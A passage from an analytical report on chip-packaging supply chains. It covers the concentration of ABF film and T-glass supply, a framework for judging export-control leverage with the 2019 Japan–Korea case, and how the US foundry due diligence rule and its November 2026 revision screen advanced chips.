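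Nittobo is doubling its yarn output in Taiwan and shipping the yarn to Japan for weaving. Nan Ya Plastics, a Taiwanese competitor, is expected to weave about 20 percent of Nittobo's cloth by 2027. These steps add supply but make that supply more dependent on Taiwan. A blockade of the island would stop most CoWoS packaging and also cut off part of the T-glass that packagers elsewhere need.

### The shortage of film

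In June 2026, Ajinomoto's chief executive, Shigeo Nakamura, said that the company's existing capacity for making its build-up film (ABF) would cover demand until 2030, according to DIGITIMES's *味之素看好ABF需求至2030年 AI需求引爆擴產不輕言漲價* (2026).

Three reports in August pointed the other way. On August 5, Wang (2026) reported in *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills* that Nvidia, AMD and the largest cloud companies had reserved capacity through 2028 and were pressing suppliers to plan more capacity for 2029 and 2030. On August 19, James (2026), in *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%*, relayed a report that Ajinomoto had told customers in mainland China to expect 30 percent less film. A week later, Song reported that Ajinomoto was giving priority to AI and other high-specification products and that its lines had been nearly full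 in the second quarter.

Nakamura's forecast and the August reports can both be right. Quartr notes that Ajinomoto can raise output by moving from a single shift to several, so its lines may be full only during the hours they now run. The company also opened a plant in Gunma in 2025 and plans to expand capacity in phases until 2030. Palliser expects the investment to add about 50 percent to capacity by then, and forecasts that ABF sales will grow by more than 30 percent a year for two years. Part of that growth would come from higher prices, but if volumes grew that fast, they would use up the added capacity in about a year and a half.

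Ajinomoto expects its next plant, in Gifu Prefecture, to begin production in 2032. It is buying the land for ¥1.2 billion and plans to start building in 2028. Until the plant opens, any increase in film output will have to come from the company's existing sites and contractors. Ajinomoto makes the varnish, the liquid resin that becomes the film, and outsources the other steps, so an analyst also needs to identify those contractors.

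### What happened to the price

Reports on the price of ABF conflict. On March 31, 2026, Palliser publicly called for a rise of more than 30 percent. In May, DIGITIMES's *Ajinomoto raises ABF substrate film prices 30%* reported that Ajinomoto had told substrate makers to expect a 30 percent rise from the third quarter, and that Taiwanese makers had confirmed receiving the notice. In June, Wccftech's *MSG Maker, Ajinomoto, To Raise Prices By 30%* still called the rise a rumour. On June 12, Nakamura told the Wall Street Journal that Ajinomoto had not raised prices and would not do so just because it could, according to 이 (2026), in *[반도체 진주, 일본서 캔다] 아지노모토 ②버릴 뻔한 조미료 부산물, AI 칩 떠받치다*. He argued that people find ways to avoid a product once it becomes too expensive.

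The first half of Nakamura's statement is compatible with the notice, because the third quarter had not begun. The second half is harder to reconcile with it. In Ajinomoto's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), from August, an executive reported that sales of functional materials, the business that includes ABF, were 50 percent higher than a year earlier and pointed to strong demand and a better mix of products. But that quarter ended on June 30, before any price rise was due. Ajinomoto raised its forecast again after the half-year to September, which could reflect higher prices, higher volumes or more expensive types of film. The evidence supports a notice in May, but not a firm conclusion that customers now pay 30 percent more.

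Palliser defended its demand by claiming that ABF accounts for less than 0.1 percent of an AI chip's price. Palliser is an activist investor and may profit if Ajinomoto's shares rise. Its figure is based on estimates that the substrate costs less than 1 percent of the price of a processor selling for $30,000 to $40,000, and that film makes up about a tenth of the substrate's cost. The film in one processor would then cost less than $40, and a 30 percent rise would add less than $12.

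Ajinomoto's sales suggest that the claim is about right. Its electronic materials business had sales of ¥100.7 billion, or roughly $650 million, in the year to March 2026. Divided among the 26 million high-end AI chips that DIGITIMES expects for 2027, that comes to $25 each. Sales growth by 2027 will raise this figure, but excluding the film used in PCs and ordinary servers would lower it considerably. The substrate maker cannot build the board without the film, even if it costs only $25 per chip.

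### Replacements open to any buyer

Other companies make low-expansion glass cloth. Unitika of Japan supplies an ultrathin version for smartphone chips. Taiwan Glass, the Chinese company Grace Fabric and several other Chinese manufacturers are trying to match T-glass, but Tom's Hardware reports that their yields are still too low for them to take much of the market. These companies have to reproduce both Nittobo's glass recipe and its method of melting the raw materials directly into yarn. Nan Ya's weaving deal does little to reduce buyers' dependence on Nittobo, which remains the supplier. Some Japanese companies are also developing quartz cloth, but mainly for circuit boards that carry very fast signals.

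Rival build-up films have made even less progress in AI chips. Sekisui Chemical, another Japanese company, sells one, and GII's *ABF(味之素增材膜)*, a market-research summary, describes challengers seeking approval from substrate customers. Palliser puts Ajinomoto's share of film for high-end AI data centres at about 100 percent and says customers have qualified no substitute there. Chinese companies are developing their own films, but James reports that China still makes less than 5 percent of the film it uses.

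Glass-core substrates replace the laminate core with a solid sheet of glass, which manufacturers can formulate to expand almost as little as silicon. If the expansion gap in the earlier example fell from 10 parts per million to 2, the mismatch across 100 millimetres would fall from 0.2 millimetres to 0.04. But glass is brittle, and manufacturers have to make thousands of holes through it without starting cracks. SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association, says companies are still evaluating the technology and thinks first production could begin around 2028 for selected high-performance chips.

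A glass core would remove the need for T-glass in that part of the board but not for build-up film, because the wiring layers on either side still need insulation. Widespread use of glass cores could therefore weaken Nittobo's position and leave Ajinomoto's intact. These materials are also likely to enter new designs first, because designers have to test a new chip's package anyway. For a chip already in production, the practical remedy for a shortage is more of the same material.

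### What Tokyo can restrict

Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act lets the government require a licence for exports that bear on international security. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) runs the system, as BIS does in the United States. The government can add goods to the control list by order, without a new law, as it did in July 2023 with 23 kinds of advanced chipmaking equipment. To control ABF or T-glass, it would have to define the material, for example by its thermal expansion, and decide which destinations need a licence for each shipment. In 2019, Japan began requiring a licence for each shipment of three chip and display materials to South Korea.

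Under a catch-all rule, METI can also require an exporter to get a licence for a particular shipment of unlisted goods because they might contribute to weapons. This would be easier to justify for a shipment to a military customer than for one to a factory that makes substrates for commercial data centres.

The location of each company's production limits what these powers can achieve. GII puts Japan's share of ABF production at 98.66 percent, which seems too precise but is consistent with the location of Ajinomoto's plants. Nearly all the film therefore has to pass through Japanese customs. T-glass is a less secure point of control, because cloth that Nan Ya weaves in Taiwan from Taiwanese yarn might never enter Japan.

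Finished substrates are even harder for Japan to control. Japan has no equivalent of the American foreign direct product rule, so once Unimicron has legally imported the film, Japan cannot simply stop it from selling the finished substrate to a Chinese customer. Japan could require the film's buyer to make a promise about the end user as a condition of the export licence, but it would have to check that the buyer kept it.

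The reported 30 percent cut to China was Ajinomoto's decision, and James does not attribute it to a government order. Coverage of the 2026 shortages also describes companies rationing their own output. This is only weak evidence that Tokyo has not acted, because METI can advise companies informally or refuse individual licences without announcing it. An open restriction would also risk retaliation from China. *Japan cries foul as China slaps 99.2% import duty on key chemical* (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026) reported that in September 2026 China imposed deposits of up to 99.2 percent on imports of a Japanese chipmaking chemical. Before treating either material as already controlled, an analyst should check METI's current list and ask the exporters whether their shipments to China need a licence.

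## Testing whether a concentrated input gives leverage

Ajinomoto's share of the film market and TSMC's share of AI chip packaging show that buyers depend on them, but market share alone does not give a government leverage. Leverage is the loss that denying a product would cause the target, weighed against the loss to those who deny it. A government has no leverage over a country that does not need the product, and little over one that can find another supplier before its stocks run out.

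An analyst can test for leverage by asking seven questions in order. The first four are about whether a control would reach the target, so a clear "no" to any of them can make the rest unnecessary.

1. Does the target buy the input, directly or inside another product?
2. Can the suppliers' governments lawfully stop the sale?
3. Will those governments act together?
4. Can they see it if someone resells the input to the target?
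5. How long will the target's stocks last?
6. How long is the substitution time, meaning the time the target needs to get an adequate replacement in the volume it needs?
7. Who loses more, the target or those who impose the control?

### The theory behind the questions

The economist Albert Hirschman studied how Nazi Germany arranged its trade with its neighbours in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He argued that trade can benefit both countries but one far more than the other, as Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) explain in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*. The country that would lose less if trade stopped can then threaten to stop it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, describes how a large state can deliberately create this position by steering its trade towards smaller partners and later exploiting their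 dependence. Hirschman called the resulting leverage the influence effect, and the economist Barry Eichengreen treats it as the starting point of the field now called geoeconomics.

Hirschman later criticised his own book in *Beyond asymmetry* (1978). His main objection was that the weaker country has a strong reason to escape its dependence, while the stronger one has many other concerns and may give the relationship little attention. Trade figures can therefore overstate leverage over a country that has decided to become self-sufficient, as China has in chips.

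*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) looks at whole networks instead of pairs of countries. Businesses tend to converge on a few hubs, because a hub with many users is cheaper and more useful than a small rival. A state with authority over a hub can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect"), provided it has suitable domestic laws. The United States and its allies, when they agreed, could cut a country off from SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks. On the internet, the United States could require companies to hand over information, but it had no legal means to make them shut other countries out.

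*Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) objects that this kind of theory explains a target's response by its position in the network and ignores its internal politics. A government that loses a supplier might give in, ration what it has or subsidise a replacement, and a map of suppliers cannot show which it will choose. Farrell and Newman exclude commodities with many suppliers from their argument, so it fits CoWoS much better than ordinary chip assembly.

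Clayton and colleagues model these ideas mathematically in *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026), which describes strategic inputs as widely used, valuable to the target and hard to replace. A target gives in to a threat if obeying would harm it less than losing the inputs, so a government with a strong enough threat never has to carry it out. But a government that wants to slow a rival's AI work is not asking for a concession, so it has to keep supplies cut off and bear the losses for as long as the control lasts.

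The economists' formula for the target's loss appears in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026). If the target makes none of the input at home, a simplified version of the formula makes the loss proportional to

s × [−ln(1 − c)] / (σ − 1)

Here s is the share of the target's spending that goes to the input, c is the share of the input's supply that the coalition controls, and σ measures how easily buyers can switch between foreign suppliers. At 85 percent control, −ln(0.15) is 1.90. At 95 percent, −ln(0.05) is 3.00, so ten more points of control raise the loss by 58 percent. The increase is large because the supply left for the target falls by two-thirds, from 15 percent to 5 percent.

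Ease of switching matters even more. The economists set σ, which measures it, at 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services. If spending and control were equal, losing the financial services would therefore cost 6.4 times as much as losing the goods.

The main objection to using this formula for chip materials is that it applies to the medium run, after buyers have adjusted their purchases as well as they can. A substrate maker whose customers have approved only Ajinomoto's film cannot switch at all in the first months, so its early losses would be larger than the formula suggests. The economists also acknowledge that σ is notoriously hard to estimate.

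### Whether a control would reach the target

World market share can mislead, because leverage depends on what the target uses. Nittobo dominates T-glass, but a designer whose chip fits on a small substrate with ordinary glass cloth would lose nothing if T-glass disappeared. A Chinese server maker may never buy build-up film but still depend on it, because the film is inside the substrates under its processors. The analyst has to trace the target's products back through their components to see whether they depend on the input.

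Legal authority over a supplier is also not enough if no rule covers the product, as with a material that Japan has not yet listed.

A single supplier outside the coalition can greatly weaken its leverage. Suppose a coalition controls 95 percent of supply and a member with 10 percent stays out. The coalition's share falls by only about a tenth, but by the formula the target's loss falls by 37 percent. That supplier also gains customers, which gives it a commercial reason to refuse to join.

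Resale is hard to detect when the goods are small and look alike. An exporter knows its first customer but often doesn't know who buys the goods next. Once a substrate maker has built film and glass cloth into a board, a customs officer would struggle to tell where either came from. Undetected resale adds to the target's supply, so an analyst should include an estimate of it when calculating how long the target can hold out.

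### How long before a cut begins to bind

A bank cannot store up payment messages, so it feels the loss of SWIFT at once. A factory can store materials and keep working after its supplier stops delivering. The number of months until it runs short is

T = S / (N − R)

Here S is the target's stock, N is its monthly need, and R is the supply that still arrives each month. If R is at least N, the cut never causes a shortage.

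Suppose a cut leaves the target with 25 percent of its normal supply, and the target has a stock equal to 12 months' need. It draws 0.75 months' worth from the stock each month, so the stock lasts 12 / 0.75 = 16 months. If a substitute is ready in 14 months, the target never runs short and the cut fails. If the substitute takes 30 months, the target lacks 75 percent of its need for the last 14 of them, so it loses the equivalent of 10.5 months of full production.

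The result is sensitive to leaks and rationing. If smuggling or a supplier outside the coalition raises the remaining supply from 25 to 50 percent, the same stock lasts 24 months instead of 16. If supply stays at 25 percent but the target cuts its need by a fifth, perhaps by reserving the material for its most important chips, the stock would last almost 22 months.

The same formula applies to Ajinomoto's reported 30 percent cut in film for customers in mainland China. If those customers need as much film as before the cut, a stock that would have met three months of that need would cover the shortfall for ten months. If their need has grown by 20 percent, the same stock would last six months. Their actual stocks are not public, so neither figure is a forecast.

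Advance warning gives a target time to stockpile the input and develop substitutes. Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before the American controls of December 2024. After Western countries imposed sanctions over Crimea in 2014, Russia expanded its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones. Clayton and colleagues think this helps explain why the much broader sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. They also used language models to analyse companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese firms responded to American chip controls by doing more research and development at home. Estimates of substitution time made before a control takes effect may therefore be too long.

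### Whether cheap inputs make strong levers

A common claim is that the best levers are inputs that cost almost nothing but stop production when they are missing. ABF seems to be such an input. By Palliser's estimates, an AI processor that sells for at least $30,000 contains less than $40 of the film. Denying a country $1 million of ABF could therefore stop production of at least 25,000 processors, worth $750 million or more.

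That figure overstates the loss, part of which would be a delay, because the target could keep its logic and memory chips and package them once it found more film. The film matters because customers have approved no replacement, not because its price is low. The target would lose the same 25,000 processors without substrates, which cost about ten times as much as the film inside them. If buyers could switch easily, the film's tiny share of spending would make the loss tiny, as the formula for the target's loss implies.

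An input's low price reduces the cost to the country that restricts it. If Japan blocked sales to China, Ajinomoto would lose only part of the roughly $650 million a year that its electronic materials business takes in, though Chinese retaliation could cost Japan far more.

The film's low price also helps the target stockpile it. A year's supply for a million AI processors would cost less than $40 million, a trivial sum for a government or a large chip company. Stockpiling the processors themselves would cost at least $30 billion.

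In 2026 the harder part of stockpiling ABF is finding film to buy. Wccftech reported that the shortage would extend into 2027, and a supplier that is rationing film is unlikely to sell one customer a year's stock. Cutting off a buyer's supply would therefore work better during the shortage than after Ajinomoto has expanded production.

Shelf life could also limit stockpiling. Gotro's *Polymers in Electronic Packaging* (2018) says that Ajinomoto mixes the resin and its hardener before making the film. The two must stay largely unreacted until the substrate maker heats them, typically to 180–190 °C for 90 minutes. Because the reaction needs high heat, the film has some shelf life at room temperature, but Gotro does not say how long.

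An analyst who knows the film's shelf life can easily account for it. A factory can use only as much of its original stock as it needs before the film expires. If film kept for six months, the factory could use only six months' worth of a 12-month stock. If deliveries continued at 25 percent of their normal level, it could meet its needs for eight months instead of 16. A substitute that took 14 months would arrive six months too late.

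The target could get around the film's limited shelf life by turning it into finished substrates, in which the film has already hardened. A year's substrates for a million processors would cost under $400 million on Palliser's estimates, which is still affordable. But each substrate fits only one chip design, so the stock would lose its value when the designer moved to a new chip. Glass cloth contains no hardener, so it should be easier to store than film. Shelf life therefore makes ABF harder to stockpile, but estimating how much harder would require a figure in months.

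### Japan's controls on sales to South Korea

Japan's 2019 controls on three materials give a rare chance to check the test against trade data. On July 1, Japan announced that exporters would need a separate licence for each sale to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride, photoresist or fluorinated polyimide. Chipmakers use hydrogen fluoride to etch and clean wafers, and photoresist as a light-sensitive coating in lithography. Fluorinated polyimide goes into flexible displays. The rule took effect on July 4 and also covered related technology, according to WorldECR, a trade journal. In August, Japan removed South Korea from its list of trusted export destinations, as EY (2019) reported.

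Japan's trade ministry said it had found "inappropriate cases" in South Korea's handling of the materials. News reports linked the controls to South Korean court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to pay compensation for wartime forced labour.

Market shares were a poor predictor of what happened. The first column of figures below comes from CGTN's *What materials Tokyo put on export restriction list to S. Korea?* (2019). The others come from Makioka and Zhang's *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (2024), which uses customs categories that also include many uncontrolled products.

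| Material | Japan's share of South Korean imports, January–May 2019 | Japan's share of the customs category, 2018 | Japanese exports to South Korea after the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 44% | 32% | Down 96.8% |
| Photoresist | 92% | 88% | Little change |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 94% | 21% | Little change |

Makioka and Zhang estimated the 96.8 percent fall for the third quarter of 2019 by comparing these exports with Japan's exports of similar chemicals and its exports to other countries, to separate the effect of the controls from general changes in trade. In the raw data, the volume of hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea fell by 83.7 percent between June and July (The Japan Times, 2019). Japan did not approve the first shipment under the new rules until late August (Kim, 2019, *Japan OKs 1st shipment of hydrogen fluoride to S. Korea*).

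Shipments of hydrogen fluoride probably fell furthest because Japan classes it as related to chemical weapons and examines licence applications more strictly. For photoresist, the rule covered mainly the type used in EUV lithography, which made up less than 1 percent of the customs category by weight, so the category total cannot show whether shipments of EUV photoresist fell. In December 2019, Japan again allowed three-year bulk licences for some photoresist sales.

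South Korea found other suppliers quickly. Its total imports of hydrogen fluoride hardly changed, because it bought more from the United States and Taiwan. The value of its photoresist imports from Belgium rose about tenfold in the third quarter of 2019, from a small base, and most of the increase came from a higher price per kilogram. That suggests a switch to EUV photoresist, which is far more expensive than other types. News reports identified the supplier as a joint venture between the Belgian research institute IMEC and JSR, a Japanese company. JSR was thus helping South Korea replace exports from Japan by supplying it from a plant abroad.

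Domestic production took longer. The South Korean government promised 7.8 trillion won over seven years for 100 strategic products. In January 2020, it announced that the chemical company Soulbrain could mass-produce high-purity hydrogen fluoride. In September 2020, 14 months after the controls began, Samsung said it was using domestic hydrogen fluoride in part of its production. Japanese exports of the chemical to South Korea were still well below their old level when Makioka and Zhang's data ended in May 2021.

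There is little evidence that South Korea lost much chip production. An early report, Eleven Myanmar's *South Korean firms suddenly scrambling*, found no noticeable effect on output while companies stockpiled and looked for new suppliers. South Korea's chip exports fell in volume in the last quarter of 2019, but world demand for memory was also weak, so Makioka and Zhang do not consider the evidence conclusive.

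They also estimate that South Korea's imports of chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands fell by 98.6 percent in the third quarter of 2019, and suggest that companies may have paused purchases because they lacked chemicals. A few very expensive machines make up much of this trade, so the timing of deliveries could explain part of the fall.

Japanese suppliers seem to have lost business. Makioka and Zhang found that the combined sales of four Japanese parent companies fell by about 15 percent between 2018 and 2021. Their South Korean subsidiaries sold 56 percent more in 2019–2021 than in 2016–2018, so some production probably moved to South Korea. The sample is small, and the comparison does not rule out other causes.

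Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, after a new South Korean government proposed to compensate the forced labourers through a Korean foundation. That concession is hard to attribute to the controls, because it came long after they were imposed and followed a change of government.

Japan had the legal power to stop these sales, and South Korea needed the materials. But the controls gave Japan little leverage, because suppliers in other countries kept selling and South Korean companies could use their products within months. Buyers of ABF would have a harder time finding a substitute. Japan also licensed exports instead of banning them, so the case does not show how South Korea would have coped with a complete cutoff.

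### The first questions applied to packaging

The table applies the first four questions to China. ABF does well on them because China buys it and Japan alone could stop nearly all direct exports, but Chinese companies could still buy finished substrates from Taiwan or South Korea. Foreign packaging services are the easiest to monitor, but refusing them would do little harm to a Chinese chip designer that already uses a domestic packager.

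| Input | Does China buy it? | Can governments lawfully stop it? | Which governments have to act? | Can they see diversion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging services | Probably little from abroad for its own AI chips | Yes, through Taiwanese law and the US foreign direct product rule | Taiwan and the United States; South Korea for Samsung | Fairly well, because the packager handles every chip |
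| Packaging tools | Yes, probably including Disco's cutting and grinding machines | Yes, if the rules list the machine; the Netherlands already restricts some equipment | Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea or the United States, depending on the tool | Partly; makers service the machines, but plants use them for many kinds of chips |
| ABF | Yes; China makes less than 5% of the film it uses | Yes, once Japan lists it | Japan for the film; also Taiwan and South Korea for finished substrates | Poorly once the film is in a substrate |
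| T-glass | Unclear | Yes for exports from Japan, once Japan lists it | Japan, and Taiwan for cloth woven there | Poorly once the cloth is in laminate |

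## Using chip packagers to check and count advanced chips

A packager handles every chip it finishes, so a government can use it to gather information as well as to deny customers packaging. The government can ask the packager what is in each package and let the chip ship only if the answer is satisfactory, instead of cutting the customer off.

The United States adopted this kind of control after chips that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese designer, turned up inside AI processors sold by Huawei, which was already under heavy US sanctions. The journalist Alexandra Alper describes the foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 as a response to that discovery. In a letter quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote that Huawei obtained millions of logic dies this way.

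### Why a foundry cannot check a chip by itself

BIS, the US export control agency, defines a controlled AI chip mainly by its total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × M × b

M is how many trillion multiply-and-add operations the chip can do each second, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it multiplies. A chip that does 150 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, which is the main threshold. BIS also controls chips that score at least 1,600 if their score per square millimetre of die is at least 5.92.

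A foundry, which makes chips that other companies design, cannot easily work out this score. The foundry rule, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), explains that performance is hard to judge from a design file and that contracts may forbid the foundry to analyse the file. BIS had earlier told foundries to be suspicious of products with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but then concluded that smaller chips could also exceed the performance limit. A customer could also order dies that looked harmless and pay another company to join several of them in one package.

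Other facts are easier to check. The foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and the packager knows how many dies it put in the package and whether it placed HBM beside them.

### How the foundry due diligence rule works

Since January 31, 2025, foundries and packagers have had to presume that a logic chip is a controlled AI chip if it is made with a 16/14-nanometre process or a more advanced one. These numbers are names for generations of technology, and smaller numbers mean newer generations. The rule also covers any logic chip whose transistors stand up from the silicon instead of lying flat. The presumption therefore covers many chips that have nothing to do with AI, including processors for phones, cars and laptops. A company that cannot rebut it must get any licence an AI chip would need for the same destination.

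There are three ways to rebut the presumption. The last two columns apply them to an example discussed below, a chip from a Malaysian designer that is not on the US government's approved list.

| Who vouches for the chip | What they confirm | Open to the Malaysian designer before November 19, 2026? | Open since then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An approved or authorised designer | Performance is below the limits | Only if BIS approves it | Only if BIS approves it |
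| The foundry, if it packages the chip outside China and other arms-embargoed countries | Transistor count is below the threshold | Yes | No |
| An approved packager | Transistor count is below the threshold | Yes | No |

BIS began with 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Google's parent, Alphabet. It accepts their datasheets because US agencies have vetted the companies. Other designers can be authorised if they are headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of mostly allied countries. They must have no parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country, and must let the foundry report their orders to BIS every quarter. The foundry also fills in a questionnaire about each of these designers that covers points such as whether the company lacks a website or is paying above the market price.

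A chip designer's authorised status is temporary. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) planned to tighten the rules for it in April 2026, but *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31, 2026. After that date, a designer counts as authorised only if it has applied for approval, and the status ends 180 days after the application. A designer that applies on the last day therefore keeps the status until the end of June 2027.

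The list of 24 approved packagers includes TSMC, ASE, Amkor, Intel and Samsung, as well as smaller firms such as Malaysia's KESM. BIS rejects any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so JCET's plants in South Korea and Singapore cannot qualify.

### Counting the transistors

The approved packager, or a foundry that does its own packaging, has to confirm that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. That limit stays the same for packages with HBM. For packages without HBM, which are less suited to large AI models, it rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The January 2025 text gives no higher figure for 2028, so read literally, the limit would fall back to 30 billion that year. This looks like a drafting mistake, and a company planning shipments for 2028 should ask BIS.

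The company estimates the number of transistors in a package instead of counting them. For each logic die made on a 16/14-nanometre or finer process, it multiplies the die's area by the maximum number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adds up the results. The total is usually too high, because no design fills every part of the die. If the total exceeds the limit only slightly, the company can get a better estimate by running standard design software on the chip's layout file.

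Each die in Huawei's top AI chip of 2025 would have counted as about 60 billion transistors, twice the limit. The die measures about 665 square millimetres, and TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits roughly 91 million transistors into a square millimetre. A packager could not have cleared a package containing even one of these dies.

The Malaysian chip is an easier case. Suppose it has two dies of 380 square millimetres each, made on a 12-nanometre process that fits 33 million transistors into a square millimetre. Each die counts as 12.5 billion transistors and the package as 25 billion. Before November 2026, the foundry could send the wafers to ASE, which would package the chip and confirm the count. The foundry could then treat the chip as an ordinary processor. If the designer secretly wanted four dies in each package, ASE would see them and count 50 billion transistors.

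The chip probably isn't an advanced AI processor. Nvidia's V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, used a 12-nanometre process and had 21 billion transistors on a die of 815 square millimetres. It could do 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 2,000, or about 2.5 per square millimetre. Its TPP and its TPP per square millimetre are both well below the limits.

### The gap in enforcement

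The presumption matters only where exporting an AI chip requires a licence. When BIS wrote the foundry rule, it relied on a worldwide licence requirement in another new regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. A foundry could then argue that it needed no licence to send advanced dies to an unknown company in Malaysia, even if it had to presume that they were AI chips.

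Members of Congress from both parties objected. In a letter published in July, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, told BIS that the loophole "remains open today" (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). In August, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China asked BIS to make clear that the rule was still in effect (*Moolenaar*, 2026). He also asked whether BIS had found any chips diverted to China because companies had ignored the rule. For about a year and a half, companies had good reason to doubt that they had to obey it, so an absence of known cases from that period would be weak evidence that packagers were stopping diversion.

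### What changed in November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, took effect on November 19 and formally replaced the AI Diffusion Rule with licence requirements for particular destinations. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the licence requirement now covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and three US country groups, which include China and Russia. The rule also requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that will give Chinese-owned companies access to computing power equal to more than about 760 H100s.

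BIS no longer accepts packagers' transistor counts for designers that are in any of these places or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. A foundry that packages its own chips cannot vouch for them either, so only the designer route remains.

ASE can still count the 25 billion transistors in the Malaysian company's chip, but the count no longer rebuts the presumption. Malaysia is not in the groups of countries whose designers can be authorised, so the company has to apply for approval, describe its owners, its chips and their uses, and agree to inspections by US officials. Until BIS approves the company, the foundry must treat the chip as a data-centre AI chip and get a licence to ship it to Malaysia. A Dutch company's design office in Malaysia would be better placed, because the location of the company's headquarters could qualify it for authorised status.

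BIS made the change because a chip's transistor count does not reveal who owns its designer. According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), the concern was that Chinese investors would set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, keep each chip under the threshold and have it made in South Korea or Taiwan. A buyer could then put several of these chips on one circuit board to do the work of a larger chip, although they would exchange data more slowly than dies in the same package.

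The five countries' own packaging plants can keep working for vetted designers. BIS retained a licence exception that lets foundries send AI dies abroad for manufacturing. Under the January 2025 text, the designer must be approved or authorised, and the plant must be outside the arms-embargoed countries and have no parent company in one. The change therefore affects small local designers most, and affects a Penang packager working for Nvidia or AMD much less.

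### Korean packagers and other objections

Six of the 24 approved packagers are South Korean: Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco. 이 reports that small designers without approved status were the main users of the packager route, and that the Korean industry fears losing their orders. The article appeared two days before the rule took effect, so it cannot show whether orders were lost. Any loss will depend on how many of the packagers' customers are in the affected countries and how quickly BIS approves those customers.

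The Korean complaint is reasonable. Samsung and the others passed a US review and could count the dies correctly, but BIS no longer accepts their counts for a whole group of customers. A small designer could also move its orders to a Chinese foundry and packager, where BIS would see much less. BIS could limit this risk by deciding applications quickly. But in its April 2026 notice, BIS expected the eight-month extension to lead to about 20 more approved designers, which suggests that the list will grow slowly.

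A more serious weakness is that the new licence requirement depends on the destination. A shell company could move from Malaysia to a country where AI chips can be sent without a licence. The foundry would still have to presume that its dies were controlled, but unless it discovered the Chinese owner, it would not think it needed a licence. BIS can extend the requirement to more countries, but it would probably do so only after noticing the problem. The foundry rule originally relied on a worldwide requirement, which avoided this gap but created more paperwork for honest buyers.

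Morrison Foerster notes that parts of the new rule surprised companies and will affect many industries. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, so the details may change. An analyst checking whether a particular chip can ship needs the current text of the presumption, not the 2025 version.

### Tongfu's permanent licence from AMD

These rules control the movement of dies between companies, but they cannot take back knowledge that a packager already has. The clearest example is Tongfu, a large Chinese packaging company. *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Wilcox, 2026) describes its history with AMD.

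In April 2016, AMD sold an 85 percent stake in its only two packaging plants, in Suzhou, China, and Penang, Malaysia, to affiliates of Tongfu for about $371 million. China's state chip fund supplied roughly three-quarters of the money. The US committee that screens foreign investments did not review the sale, because packaging then seemed like routine manufacturing.

AMD also licensed its packaging technology to the plants. Tongfu's filing to the Chinese securities regulator describes the licence as free, permanent and irrevocable. It remains valid even if AMD sells the 15 percent stake it kept. The plants may not transfer the licence and may use the technology only at the two sites, but they can use it for any customer.

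In a passage about the former AMD plants, the filing names HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design subsidiary, as an important customer of Tongfu. This does not show that the plants used AMD's technology for Huawei, and Wilcox found no public filing that documents the technology being used for any customer other than AMD. When investors asked whether the Penang plant packages Ascend chips, Huawei's AI processors, Tongfu declined to answer.

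The licence covers technology that AMD used at the plants around the time of the sale. AMD's later AI processors use TSMC's advanced packaging. Wilcox argues that the older processes are a foundation for newer ones, which is plausible, since any large chip needs reliable attachment to a substrate. But a company that can attach large chips reliably still has to learn how to join logic and HBM on an interposer. The licence may have saved Tongfu years of work on ordinary high-performance packages without giving it an equivalent of CoWoS.

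The US still has some power over the plants. Because Tongfu is Chinese-owned, neither plant can become an approved packager or receive controlled AI dies under the manufacturing exception. These limits have an effect when the dies come from TSMC or Samsung. But if a Chinese foundry makes the dies and Tongfu packages them, neither company needs an American datasheet or transistor count to deliver the chip to a Chinese customer.

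BIS could go further and put Tongfu on the Entity List, which would restrict its supplies from American companies. Wilcox reported in April 2026 that Tongfu was not on any US export control list. Listing it would hurt AMD, which bought $1.5 billion of services from the joint venture in the first nine months of 2025, 25 percent more than a year earlier. Wilcox believes no other supplier could take over that volume for AMD's main processors.

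The foundry rule places few restrictions on that trade. Wilcox writes that shipments of advanced chips through unapproved packagers need a licence, but under the rule an approved designer can use a datasheet to rebut the presumption that a chip is advanced, whoever packages it. AMD is an approved designer, so it can vouch for an ordinary laptop processor and still have Tongfu package it.

### From checking chips to counting them

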